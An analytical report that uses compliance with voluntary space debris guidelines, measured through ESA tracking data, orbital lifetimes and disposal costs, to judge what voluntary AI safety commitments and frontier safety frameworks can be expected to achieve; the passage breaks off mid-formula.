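# What compliance with voluntary space debris guidelines predicts for voluntary AI safety commitments

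## The debris guidelines and the AI commitments: what each asks and who checks

Spaceflight has an unusually long record of how well organisations follow nonbinding technical safety rules when compliance costs money and outsiders can watch. In 2002 a committee of space agencies published a guideline, with no legal penalty for ignoring it, on clearing dead satellites and spent rocket stages from the busiest orbits. Surveillance networks track these objects, so outsiders can see much of what operators did with them.

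The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have also made voluntary safety promises, to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Their record is short, and much of what they promised happens out of public view. The debris percentages cannot be used to predict how AI companies will behave, because lowering a satellite's orbit is very different from withholding a profitable model. But the conditions that raise or lower compliance with the debris guidelines, such as cost, private benefit or legal duty, may also affect compliance with the AI commitments.

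### Why debris needs rules at all

Space debris is every human-made object in Earth orbit that no longer works, from whole rocket stages to fragments. Debris has outnumbered working satellites since the space age began in 1957, according to the European Space Agency's latest annual report on the orbital environment (ESA, 2026).

The main worry is a chain reaction. A working Iridium satellite and the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009, producing thousands of fragments. Fragments on that scale make further collisions more likely, as *Averting 'Gravity'* (2026) explains. Donald Kessler, a NASA scientist, described this feedback in 1978, and it is now called Kessler syndrome. A runaway chain reaction takes decades to centuries to develop, according to *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025). Explosions and other break-ups without a collision still produce more debris than collisions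 do. ESA counts an average of 9.8 accidental break-ups a year over the past two decades.

*Space Sustainability* (2026) points out that an operator carrying extra fuel for disposal pays the whole cost, while the cleaner orbit benefits everyone, including rivals that spent nothing. The harm from debris also takes decades to arrive, so a firm has little reason to pay for disposal unless disposal benefits it in some other way.

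The guidelines single out two regions for protection. Low Earth orbit reaches up to 2,000 km altitude, and there thin air slowly drags objects down. Geostationary orbit is the ring about 36,000 km up where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and no air drag clears it. The protected band around that ring extends 200 km above and below it and 15 degrees of latitude to either side of the equator. Bringing a satellite down from such a height would take far too much fuel, so operators push it upwards instead, into a graveyard orbit. The guidelines include a formula for the minimum climb:

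235 km + (1,000 × C_R × A/m)

Here C_R measures how strongly sunlight pushes on the satellite, and A/m is its area in square metres divided by its mass without fuel in kilograms. The 235 km is the 200 km half-width of the band plus 35 km, the most that the pull of the Sun and Moon and the Earth's uneven gravity can later lower the orbit. A satellite with a C_R of 1.3 and 0.02 square metres per kilogram would have to climb 261 km.

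### What the space agencies wrote

The guidelines come from the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC). American agencies had adopted internal debris policies in the late 1980s, and their talks with Russian, Japanese and European counterparts led to the committee's founding in 1993 (National Academies, *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes*, 2018). The committee now has 13 member agencies and three associates, and China took over the chair from Britain this year (UK Space Agency, 2026). The members are governmental or intergovernmental bodies, and many of them fly spacecraft. Commercial operators are not members, though the guidelines also cover their satellites. According to *Space Debris Mitigation Standards*, a summary of such rules kept by the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), drafting began in October 1999 and the committee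 adopted the text by consensus in October 2002.

The four aims have not changed since then. First, operators should release no debris in normal operation. In the early decades, designers routinely let sensor covers and separation mechanisms float off. Second, operators should prevent break-ups, largely through passivation, which means emptying tanks and discharging batteries at the end of a mission so that the object does not explode later. Third, they should carry out post-mission disposal, which means removing a satellite or rocket stage from a busy orbit once its work is over. Fourth, they should avoid collisions by estimating the risk at the design stage and manoeuvring when tracking data show a collision risk.

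The original *Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee space debris mitigation guidelines* (2002) used soft wording on disposal, asking operators to bring objects out of low orbit, or at least shorten their stay there, "whenever possible". The committee called 25 years a "reasonable and appropriate" limit on the time an object spends in orbit after its mission, a limit known as the 25-year rule. The 2002 text set no target success rate for disposal.

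The United Nations guidelines are even less specific than the IADC's. A UN subcommittee had debated debris since 1994 and received the IADC's proposals in 2003. A working group of member states then redrafted them, and the General Assembly endorsed the result on 22 December 2007. UNOOSA's *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines* (2010) reproduces the seven guidelines, none of which contains the 25-year figure. They are explicitly not binding under international law, allow justified exceptions, and leave implementation to each state's own mechanisms. The drafters preferred general, qualitative rules because more countries would accept them. Measuring compliance therefore requires the IADC's numbers.

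The first revision, in 2007, only clarified the guidelines, and new numerical targets came thirteen years later. IADC (2020) dropped "whenever possible" from the low-orbit rule and added that disposal should have at least a 90% probability of success. It also warned that large constellations, which are fleets of satellites run as one system, might need a higher probability of success or shorter lifetimes in orbit. IADC (2021) added that a satellite retired from geostationary orbit should stay out of the protected band for at least 100 years, and that the probability of an accidental explosion during operations should be below 1 in 1,000. The current text, IADC (2025), keeps 90% as the minimum for disposal, with 99% as the goal, and calls for a remaining lifetime "as short as practicable", with 25 years as the outer limit. It also recommends making small objects easier to track and has a new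 section on constellations, which covers the spacing between satellites and between fleets. The 25-year limit has therefore stood for over two decades while the wording around it became stricter, and some regulators have moved to five years on their own.

The 90% target is a probability of success that engineers should design into each mission. A single satellite either leaves orbit or stays, so its outcome doesn't reveal that probability. Outside observers can only compare the target with the share of a group of objects that succeeded.

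### Who can check a satellite

The IADC guidelines do not provide for an inspector. They recommend that each project write a debris plan with a table showing how it meets the guidelines, but not that it publish the plan. ESA checks compliance using tracking data. It combines the US military's orbital catalogue with a Russian one and its own spacecraft database, and since 2017 it has published yearly estimates of global compliance with the guidelines. The IADC also issues an annual report with compliance data.

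This kind of checking has limits. Observers can only predict, from estimates of drag, whether an object will fall within 25 years. From the ground, dodging debris, routine orbit-keeping and venting leftover fuel can all look alike, so passivation is much harder to verify than disposal, though the same guidelines cover both. ESA also deliberately leaves out who owns each object, so its report can show whether compliance is rising or falling but not which operators are responsible.

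### What the AI companies promised

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple signed in July 2024. The text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight promises, which the companies intended to keep until regulation on the same issues came into force. Some of the promised acts are easier for outsiders to observe than others.

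| Commitment | What the company promises | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, including help with weapons, hacking and self-copying | Whatever the company publishes about the tests |
| Information sharing | Join or create a forum for exchanging findings on risks and on attempts to get round safeguards | Membership, seldom the content |
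| Security of model weights | Guard the numbers that make up a trained model against theft and insiders | Very little, since details could help a thief |
| Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties, contests or prizes to people who find weaknesses | That the scheme exists, and its terms |
| Marking AI content | Attach watermarks or provenance data to AI-made sound and images, and provide a tool to detect them | Nearly everything: anyone can test the output |
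| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limits and safety tests for each significant new model | The report, though not what it omits |
| Research on societal risks | Support work on bias, privacy and child protection, and empower safety teams | Papers and announcements, not a team's influence |
| Society's greatest challenges | Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | Projects, with no measure of how much is enough |

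At first, the commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never led the field could sign and have few obligations. The companies that signed in September each agreed to cover any model stronger than their own previous best. A more lasting gap, which Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, is that nothing in the text tied the decision to release a model to the results of red-teaming. A company could find a serious danger, release the model anyway, and still have kept its promise to test.

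Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, call the lack of any monitoring mechanism a key design flaw. They add that only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish evidence, and that the wording was often too vague to settle what would count as fulfilment. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders therefore can't tell whether it kept a commitment, whereas a dead satellite left at 800 km is clear evidence that its operator didn't follow the debris guidelines.

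### From Seoul to the frontier safety frameworks

Later that year, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* outlined a link that had been missing between test results and release decisions. Published ahead of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, it described "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets in advance the level of risk that should trigger action and commits to specific protective measures for when a model reaches it. Six companies published outlines of their safety policies for the summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

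In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments turned the idea into a shared commitment at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as kept in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists 16 companies, including the large American developers and firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. The UK government's page of the same title (2024) records that more had joined by February 2025. Each signatory promised that before the next summit, in France, it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks.

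A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the Seoul text, the company should assess its models before release and, where appropriate, during training. It should define thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it chose them. It should also set out protective measures, such as changes to the model's behaviour or tighter security for its weights. It should continue developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk stays below the threshold, and in the extreme case it commits "not to develop or deploy" the model at all. For instance, a company might set its threshold at giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, test every new model for that ability, and hold back any model that shows it until the safeguards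 are good enough.

That last promise is by far the most expensive to keep in any of these documents, and the company that made it picks the threshold, usually runs the tests, and judges the remaining risk. Signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that governments should have a say in the thresholds where appropriate. But they may withhold information if sharing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They also need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in the assessment. The published thresholds are not always usable either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company it examined below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without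 a measurable condition.

The IADC's 25-year limit is the same for every operator, and the IADC can change it only if its member agencies agree. An AI company, by contrast, writes its own limit and may revise it alone, provided that it publishes the change and its reasons.

### Compliance, cause and sufficiency

A single compliance figure tends to blur three questions: whether operators followed the rule, whether they did so because of it, and whether following it was enough to prevent the harm.

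Many satellites fly so low that they will fall out of orbit within the 25-year limit whatever their operators do. This is called natural compliance. The headline rate, the share of all objects that meet the limit, includes these satellites. The needed-action rate excludes them and gives the share of successes among objects that could meet the limit only by a deliberate manoeuvre. The two rates can differ widely, and only the needed-action rate reflects a choice to spend fuel on disposal.

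It is harder to establish whether the rule caused the behaviour. The IADC describes its guidelines as a record of "existing practices", so some operators were already doing these things before 2002 and would presumably have continued anyway. A guideline can also change what an operator does without producing compliance. An operator may add fuel and a disposal plan because of the guideline, then lose contact with the satellite, which counts as a failure. ESA's figures partly capture such cases because they separate insufficient attempts from no attempt. On the AI side, the White House text includes private motives for keeping the commitments, describing red-teaming as essential to successful products and model weights as core intellectual property. A company that guards its weights has kept its word, but it would probably have guarded them anyway. Wang and colleagues want companies to publish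 what they did about each commitment, partly to clarify what the commitment changed.

Every operator could meet the 90% disposal target and the orbits could still grow more dangerous. Disposal stops new debris from accumulating but leaves existing fragments where they are, and ESA expects collisions among them to keep adding debris in low orbit even if nobody launches again. ESA estimates that a 90% success rate will not by itself reduce the amount of debris, and that the rate needs to approach 100%. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) models large fleets, assuming near-perfect collision avoidance and 99% disposal success under a five-year limit, which is better than most real satellites manage. Its early results still point away from relying on disposal and passivation in their traditional form.

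An AI company could likewise follow its framework fully and still release a harmful model, because it set the threshold too high or never thought to test for the danger. The second failure is plausible because most of the companies assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

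## Tracking data: how many satellites and rocket stages are cleared from orbit

Since 2020, operators of mid-sized satellites have met the 25-year rule 92%, 87% or 8% of the time, depending on which satellites one counts. All three figures follow from the tracking data in ESA's May 2026 annual report. They differ so much because most of these satellites operated in orbits that already met the 25-year limit.

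### From tracking data to a compliance rate

To judge whether an object complies, ESA needs to know when its mission ended, how long it will stay in orbit after that, and whether the operator tried to shorten the stay. ESA infers this from the object's orbit rather than asking the owners. Some owners wouldn't answer and others are hard to identify, so a count based on replies would be biased.

ESA judges when a satellite with an engine has retired by finding its last orbit correction in the tracking data. Some operators manoeuvre rarely towards the end of a mission, so ESA waits for a full calendar year without a correction before it treats the mission as over, unless the satellite has already re-entered under control. The 2026 edition therefore covers satellites that retired from low orbit up to the end of 2024. Rocket stages finish their work soon after launch and need no such wait, so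 their record runs to the end of 2025. Some stages come down before any surveillance network has catalogued them, and ESA adds these from launch information so that they are counted as successes.

Many small satellites have no engine, so no last manoeuvre marks the end of their mission. The end dates ESA gives them are statistical guesses, based on the measured lifetimes of manoeuvring satellites that do the same kind of work, such as science or communications.

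The next step is to predict when the object will fall. That depends largely on how strongly the thin air slows it, which engineers express as a ballistic coefficient:

B = m / (A × c_D)

Here m is the mass in kilograms, A is the area facing the direction of travel in square metres, and c_D is a drag coefficient that depends on shape. Objects with a low B fall sooner. The Orion 38, a small American rocket stage, has a mass of 216 kg, an average area of 1.7 square metres and a drag coefficient of about 2, which gives a B of about 64 kg per square metre. Where it can, ESA calculates B from how an object's orbit changed over a long period without manoeuvres. It then projects the orbit forward from the last known position to re-entry.

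This calculation depends on the Sun's activity, which rises and falls over about 11 years. When the Sun is active, the upper atmosphere becomes denser and objects fall faster. *Status of the Space Environment* (Stevenson, Letizia and colleagues, 2025) describes how ESA now accounts for this. For any object likely to stay up between 5 and 50 years, ESA repeats the calculation with start dates a year apart over a whole solar cycle and takes the median result. For very elongated orbits, where predictions vary more, it uses the more cautious 90th percentile. One object in the paper would exceed the 25-year limit if it retired when the Sun was quiet, but its median result is within the limit.

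ESA then compares the orbit in which the object worked with the orbit in which its operator left it, and sorts the object into one of seven classes. If the working orbit was too high, there are three classes, for a successful manoeuvre, an insufficient one or no attempt. If the working orbit already met the limit and the object stayed there, ESA classes it as naturally compliant. If the operator moved it anyway, there is one class for moves to another orbit that meets the limit, which is the usual result, and another for moves to an orbit that doesn't, which is very rare. The seventh class is controlled re-entry, in which the operator steers the object down at a chosen time and place. The classes cover only the object's orbit, not whether it was passivated.

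### Errors and revisions

*Post Mission Disposal Considerations for Rocket Stages* (Ayala Fernández, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) compared the predictions of ESA's standard orbital lifetime software with the actual lifetimes of 770 rocket stages that had re-entered. For the 340 stages in low orbits, the errors had a standard deviation of around 30% of the true lifetime, even when the software used the solar activity that actually occurred. The international standard for these estimates recommends a margin of 5%.

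The other 430 stages were on elongated orbits that dip into the low region and swing far out again. For them the standard deviation was well over 100%. The Sun's gravity can slowly raise the lowest point of such an orbit until drag has little effect, and a small difference at the start determines whether that happens. The researchers conclude that predictions for stages affected this way deserve little or no confidence.

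Errors of 30% matter most near the limit. A stage that the software expects to fall after 20 years may take 26, while a satellite in an orbit that will last for centuries will exceed the limit on any forecast. The errors don't simply cancel out across objects, because a weak solar cycle can keep many of them in orbit too long at the same time. The cycle that began around 2008 was unusually weak, and many stages stayed up longer than a forecast based on the previous cycle would have predicted.

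ESA also recalculates the record for each edition, and an object's class can change from year to year until it becomes final after 25 years. Since its 2020 edition, ESA has no longer counted raising a satellite out of the top of low Earth orbit as a success, because the IADC guidelines never endorsed it. The start of a new solar cycle shifted the estimates in 2021, and ESA adopted the method of sampling the whole cycle in 2025. Comparing rates from successive reports therefore mixes changes in behaviour with changes in method, so it is only safe to read a trend within a single edition.

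### One group of satellites, three rates

The table gives ESA's figures for the share of satellites in each class. It covers satellites in low Earth orbit whose missions ended since 2020, except crewed spacecraft and their cargo ships. An orbit is "short-lived" if it decays within 25 years. The shares don't add up to exactly 100% because ESA rounds them.

| What happened | Meets the limit | 100 to 1,000 kg | Over 1,000 kg |
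|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled re-entry | Yes | 0.3% | 9% |
| Short-lived orbit, no action | Yes | 40.0% | 37% |
| Short-lived orbit, moved anyway | Yes | 51.0% | 4% |
| Orbit too high, manoeuvre succeeded | Yes | 0.7% | 6% |
| Short-lived orbit, left in one that lasts too long | No | 0.1% | None |
| Orbit too high, manoeuvre fell short | No | 0.9% | 4% |
| Orbit too high, no attempt | No | 7.1% | 39% |

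ESA publishes matching charts labelled 1990, 2000 and 2010. Each appears to cover every mission that ended from the named year onwards, although the captions describe a breakdown "per decade". The chart for 1990 puts a third of mid-sized satellites in the class that moved out of an already short-lived orbit, which makes sense only if the chart includes the recent constellations. The older charts therefore can't be used to describe the 1990s or the 2000s. This doesn't affect the table, because the charts labelled 2020 cover the same missions under either reading.

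The headline rate of 92% for satellites of 100 to 1,000 kg is the sum of the percentages for the four classes that meet the limit (0.3 + 40.0 + 51.0 + 0.7).

ESA also publishes a rate that leaves out natural compliance. Dropping the 40.0% that needed no action and took none leaves 52.0 successes out of about 60, or 87%. Stevenson and Letizia, who also work on ESA's annual report, explain with their colleagues that the successes include satellites that moved even though their orbits already met the limit. In this mass range, those satellites make up nearly all of the successes, so 87% is a less impressive result than ESA's summary implies by describing the rate as covering satellites "in a non-compliant orbit".

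The needed-action rate also excludes them, so it covers only the 8.7% of satellites (0.7 + 0.9 + 7.1) whose orbits were too high. Successful manoeuvres account for 0.7 of those 8.7 percentage points, or 8%.

Operators who moved satellites out of short-lived orbits reduced the chance of a collision by bringing them down sooner than the rule required. But their conduct doesn't show how often operators dispose of satellites that would stay in orbit for a century if the rule were ignored. Only the 8.7% is evidence of that, and it is imperfect because tracking can't distinguish an operator who was unwilling to act from one whose satellite died first. Both are recorded as "no attempt".

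For satellites over 1,000 kg, the same calculations give a headline rate of about 56%, a rate without natural compliance of 31% (19 of 62), and a needed-action rate of 12% (6 of 49).

This last figure is uncertain because ESA puts all controlled re-entries in one class, whether or not the satellite would have come down in time by itself. The calculation above leaves them out. If all of them were necessary to meet the limit, the needed-action rate for heavy satellites would rise to 15 out of 58, or 26%, so the true rate is between 12% and 26%. For satellites of 100 to 1,000 kg, which rarely make controlled re-entries, counting them the same way raises the rate only from 8% to 11%.

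The table below shows the rates for all four of ESA's mass groups. Controlled re-entries count toward the headline rate but not the needed-action rate. The last two columns apply the five-year limit that ESA adopted for its own missions in 2023.

| Mass | Headline, 25 years | Needed-action, 25 years | Headline, 5 years | Needed-action, 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kg | 99% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
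| 10 to 100 kg | 88% | 3% | 67% | 1% |
| 100 to 1,000 kg | 92% | 8% | 88% | 18% |
| Over 1,000 kg | 56% | 12% | 40% | 6% |

The lightest satellites have the best headline rate and the worst needed-action rate. Hardly any of them manoeuvre, so whether they meet the limit depends mostly on how low they start. Among mid-sized satellites, the stricter five-year limit lowers the headline rate but more than doubles the needed-action rate. The needed-action rate rises because a satellite whose orbit would take ten years to decay now needs a manoeuvre, and some operators had already brought such satellites down within five years. For the heaviest satellites, both rates fall under the stricter limit.

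### Constellations, rocket stages and the geostationary ring

Constellations dominate the figures for mid-sized satellites, and ESA attributes a natural compliance level of almost 90% to their low orbits. Other satellites are also moving to lower orbits. Stevenson and colleagues found that 80% of the satellites launched in 2024, inside and outside constellations, went to orbits that decay within 25 years, and 70% of the constellation satellites went to orbits that decay within five. In slides prepared in June, ESA (2026) likewise reported that the most popular orbits now fall under the 25-year limit "by selection".

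A single fleet can change the global success rate, which jumped when a telecommunications company took down its old constellation in 2018 and 2019. ESA reports that between 5% and 85% of satellites successfully cleared low orbit in the past decade, excluding natural compliance, and that the rate is rising. Much of that range reflects which fleets were retiring at the time. For satellites outside constellations, ESA's forecasting model uses a success rate of 15%, based on what operators have achieved since 2017. That is close to the needed-action rates above and far below the headline rates.

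Rocket stages have a better record than satellites, and more of it comes from deliberate action. Excluding natural compliance, between 45% and 90% of stages have cleared low orbit in the current decade, and between 50% and 95% at least made an attempt. ESA describes a steady rise that is now levelling off. Much of the improvement comes from controlled re-entry after launch, which rose from 10% to over 65% in ten years. Controlled re-entry also protects people on the ground, because operators can aim the surviving pieces away from them.

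Ayala Fernández and colleagues calculated how long 945 rocket stages launched between 2016 and 2023 would have stayed in orbit without disposal manoeuvres. Of the 23 rocket families with more than five launches, only 8 would have averaged less than 25 years. With the manoeuvres operators actually made, 16 did. Many launch operators therefore shorten the time their stages spend in orbit, whereas most satellite operators rely on natural orbital decay.

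One company also strongly affects the global percentage for rocket stages. SpaceX's Falcon rockets accounted for 257 of the 945 stages, and 209 of those re-entered under control. The worldwide rate can therefore rise because many operators have improved, or because an operator that already clears most of its stages has launched more often.

No satellite clears geostationary orbit naturally, so the overall compliance rate is the same as the rate for satellites that needed action. Over the past decade, between 85% and 100% of operators tried to clear their satellites from this orbit, and between 70% and 90% succeeded. At most about 20 satellites retire there each year, so a single failure changes the annual rate by five percentage points or more. Compliance was notably poor in 2015 and 2022.

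In ESA's data, operators successfully clear perhaps 12% to 26% of the heavy low-orbit satellites that need a manoeuvre, and 70% to 90% of geostationary satellites. The IADC guidelines cover both groups and are nonbinding for both, so the existence of a guideline can't explain the gap. The cost of the manoeuvre and the operator's own interest in a clear orbit are more likely explanations.

### Older estimates

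Published figures were much lower a few years ago. In May 2020, J.C. Liou, the head of NASA's debris office, put worldwide compliance with the 25-year rule at "far less than 50 percent", according to Breaking Defense's *Most Satellite Operators Fail To Follow Space Debris Rules*. In *NASA's Efforts to Mitigate the Risks Posed by Orbital Debris* (2021), the agency's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), gave a worldwide average of 20% to 30%, compared with about 96% for NASA's own missions.

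NASA's figure of 20% to 30% is a worldwide average from before the big constellations began to retire satellites in large numbers, while the 92% covers a single mass group that those constellations dominate. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that operators became three or four times as conscientious.

*Sun-synchronous spacecraft compliance with international space debris guidelines* (Schild and Noomen, 2022), a study from Delft University of Technology, shows how a rate can climb that fast. It examined satellites in Sun-synchronous orbits, which are popular for photographing the Earth because they take a satellite over each place at the same local time of day. Using a method similar to ESA's, Schild and Noomen detected manoeuvres to find when a satellite stopped working, modelled the mission length of satellites without engines, and calculated how long each would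 remain in orbit.

Compliance was between 20% and 40% before 2014 and reached 95% in 2018. The rate was 86% for satellites under 10 kg and 35% for heavier ones. Schild and Noomen found that compliance came mostly from choosing a working orbit low enough to decay and less from lowering the orbit at the end of the mission.

Choosing a low orbit may be a response to the guideline. An operator who gives up some altitude to meet the 25-year rule has made a real concession, arguably a more dependable one than a promise to manoeuvre years later with an ageing engine. The needed-action rate excludes such operators and counts only those who chose high orbits regardless. It may therefore make operators as a whole look less willing to comply than they are, and it probably understates the guideline's effect. But a low orbit can also suit an operator for reasons unrelated to debris, and tracking data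 don't show why an orbit was chosen, so the headline rate probably overstates that effect.

### Whether better disposal would be enough

In *Effectiveness of Satellite Postmission Disposal To Limit Orbital Debris Population Growth*, Liou simulated 200 years of low Earth orbit at different levels of compliance with the 25-year rule. If nobody complied, there were an average of 147 collisions, 71 of them catastrophic, meaning the object struck broke up completely. At 50% compliance there were 76 collisions, and at 95% there were 45, of which 26 were catastrophic. The first 50 percentage points of compliance prevented 71 collisions, and the next 45 prevented 31. Even at 95%, the number of objects larger than 10 cm grew by more than half.

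NASA completed that study in 2012, and its assumptions now look optimistic. The model repeated the launch traffic of 2004 to 2011, before the large constellations, and assumed that no newly launched object would explode. However, it also left out collision avoidance, which made the result more pessimistic.

In its current projection, ESA starts with the objects in orbit on 1 January 2025 and assumes that present behaviour continues for 200 years. Launches outside constellations repeat the pattern of 2017 to 2025, explosions continue at the recent rate, and each constellation follows its public plans. ESA assumes that disposal succeeds for 70% of rocket stages and 15% of satellites outside constellations. Where it has no better information about a constellation, it assumes 90%, which is the IADC's minimum target rather than an observed result. Under these assumptions, the collision rate grows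 exponentially.

For comparison, ESA simulated launch traffic at its 2014 level with operators meeting the 90% target under the 25-year rule. It uses the resulting risk as the threshold for a sustainable environment, while acknowledging that any such choice is subjective. If present behaviour continues, the simulated risk ends at four times that threshold. Part of the excess comes from growth in traffic, so raising compliance from 15% to 90% would not by itself bring the risk down to the threshold.

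Stricter rules could do more if operators followed them. Stevenson and colleagues simulated a five-year limit with a 90% success rate, rising to 95% for constellations of more than 100 satellites. They also assumed that every operator avoids every foreseeable collision and that explosions stop within 18 years. Under these assumptions, growth is much flatter instead of exponential. They describe the scenario as an ideal, and satellites outside constellations are currently far below the success rates it requires.

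Most of the present danger comes from objects that their operators can no longer control. ESA scores the risk from each object in low orbit by multiplying its chance of a catastrophic collision by the damage the fragments would do to working satellites. Dead objects account for 96% of the total risk, and spent rocket stages alone account for 65%. The riskiest of them cluster around 850 km, where drag takes a very long time to bring down heavy objects. Working satellites, including all the constellations, account for only about 5%, but ESA's estimate assumes that operators will successfully dispose of 90% of them.

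New rocket stages add to this stock very unevenly. Ayala Fernández and colleagues estimated the chance that each of their 945 stages will hit something larger than 1 cm before it re-enters:

P = 1 − exp(−A × Σ ρ v Δt)

For each layer of altitude the stage passes through, ρ is the density of debris, v is the speed of the stage and Δt is the time it spends there. The sum of ρvΔt over all the layers, multiplied by the stage's area A, gives the expected number of hits. That number depends on the stage's size and the density of debris as well as the time in orbit, but the 25-year rule limits only the time.

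Three Chinese rocket families, Long March 2, 4 and 6, accounted for over 75% of the risk from all the stages in the study. The expected number of hits was more than one for each family. Long March 4 and 6 stages stay in orbit for more than 80 years on average, so their high risk is unsurprising. Nearly 90% of Long March 2 stages meet the 25-year rule, but the family still accounts for 30% of the total risk because its stages are large and many pass through the crowded orbits around 800 km during their permitted years in orbit. ESA's standard for its own missions now also requires the chance of a collision between the end of the mission and re-entry to stay below 1 in 1,000. Stevenson and colleagues found dead objects that exceed this limit with as little as two years left in orbit.

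## Comparisons between operators: cost and private benefit

The same nonbinding guidelines cover every operator, but some groups follow them far more closely than others. Comparing these groups can help identify the conditions that raise or lower compliance. The widest gap is between geostationary orbit, where most operators clear away their retired satellites, and the upper part of low Earth orbit, where few do.

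### What leaving each orbit costs

Engineers measure a manoeuvre by the change in speed it requires, which determines how much fuel the satellite burns. *The Economics of Space Debris in Perspective*, a 2021 Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) paper by Undseth, Jolly and Olivari, puts the climb from geostationary orbit to a graveyard orbit at about 11 metres per second. A satellite uses about the same amount in three months of station-keeping, the small corrections that hold it in position. In low orbit, the change required depends on altitude. Below about 600 km, air drag brings a satellite down soon enough to meet the 25-year rule without a manoeuvre. From 2,000 km, meeting the rule can take more than 450 metres per second, about forty times the geostationary figure.

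The rocket equation converts these speeds into fuel:

fuel share = 1 − exp(−Δv / v_e)

Here Δv is the change in speed and v_e is the exhaust speed. A simple chemical thruster, which might have an exhaust speed of 2,200 metres per second, burns 0.5% of the satellite's mass in the geostationary manoeuvre and 18.5% in the descent from 2,000 km. Iacomino, Rossi and Saputo, in a 2022 chapter for the OECD, likewise say that disposal fuel can make up as much as 20% of a spacecraft's mass. An electric thruster, with exhaust perhaps seven times as fast, would need about 3% for the same descent, or somewhat more because it lowers the orbit in a slow spiral.

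But 2,000 km is the top of low Earth orbit. The greatest concentration of low-orbit satellites was between 800 and 1,000 km, according to a paper on disposal incentives by Reesman, Gleason and colleagues at the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government. Lowering one side of an orbit from 800 km to 500 km, which is often enough to meet the 25-year rule, takes a velocity change of about 80 metres per second. With the same chemical thruster, this uses propellant equal to 3.6% of the satellite's mass, about seven times as much as geostationary disposal rather than forty times.

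Hardware probably matters as much as fuel. A geostationary satellite can't hold its position without an engine, so its operator has already paid for one and only has to save some fuel for disposal. Many low-orbit satellites can do their work without an engine or a guidance system. To dispose of them, their operators have to buy, test and launch equipment whose only purpose is to destroy the satellite. Reesman and colleagues point out that this does nothing for the mission or for revenue.

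### What geostationary operators gain

Undseth and colleagues give four reasons for the better record in geostationary orbit. Satellites there are worth more, so their owners tolerate less risk, and disposal costs less relative to the whole mission. In low orbit, monitors find it harder to trace objects to their operators, and operators lack good data on the danger from debris.

Geostationary satellites are typically worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They work for 15 to 20 years, so three months' worth of fuel is less than 2% of their working life. Low-orbit satellites are much cheaper and often last only two to five years, and constellation owners insure themselves by launching spares. In 2018, operators insured 43% of geostationary satellites in orbit but only 6% of those in low orbit. The average insured amount was about $127 million for a geostationary satellite and $59 million for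 a low-orbit one.

Poor data on risk is a less convincing explanation. The main US network tracks objects as small as about 10 cm in low orbit, but only those larger than about 1 m in geostationary orbit. If operators skipped disposal because they didn't know the danger, those in geostationary orbit should have the worse record, but they don't.

Geostationary operators are not responding to an immediate threat either. In an earlier ESA paper also titled *Status of the Space Environment*, Frey and Lemmens (2017) estimated that satellites and rocket stages in low orbit would collide with objects larger than 10 cm about once every seven years. Their figure for geostationary orbit works out to about once every 3,000 years. The estimate ignores smaller debris and assumes that satellites don't manoeuvre to avoid collisions, but those simplifications are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

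The benefit to geostationary operators is therefore mostly long-term. They earn some of the largest revenues in the space economy from one narrow ring, where there is no air drag to remove what they leave behind. In 2025, ESA counted nearly 1,900 satellites near the ring, fewer than 600 of them under control. More than 1,000 were drifting around it, and about 200 were swinging back and forth around its two stable points. A company that expects to use the ring for decades has good reason not to add to the uncontrolled satellites.

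However, a shared interest doesn't guarantee that operators will act on it. Each geostationary operator would be slightly better off if all the others moved their old satellites out of the ring and it kept its last three months of service. This temptation is easy to resist because moving a satellite means giving up only those three months.

### Free-riding in low orbit

Economists call an orbit a common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep anyone out and each user leaves less for the rest. Iacomino and colleagues compared a single operator's cost of disposing of its satellites with the losses this might prevent when 50%, 80% or 100% of objects leave orbit. The operator has little incentive to comply when few others do, because its effort barely reduces its own risk of collision. The incentive is also weak when nearly all others comply, because the orbit is already fairly safe and the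 operator can save its fuel while benefiting from their restraint. This part of the analysis is qualitative and does not include an estimate of the cost or collision rate at which disposal would become worthwhile.

Operators as a group have much more at stake. In 150-year simulations, Iacomino and colleagues found that raising compliance with the 25-year rule from 50% to 80%, along with slightly better collision avoidance, cut collisions by about 26%.

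Rao, Moretto and colleagues (2023), in *OPUS*, built a model that combines orbital physics with the economics of launching. In it, small operators keep adding satellites at a given altitude until a further one earns no profit:

R − r − μ − P − τ = 0

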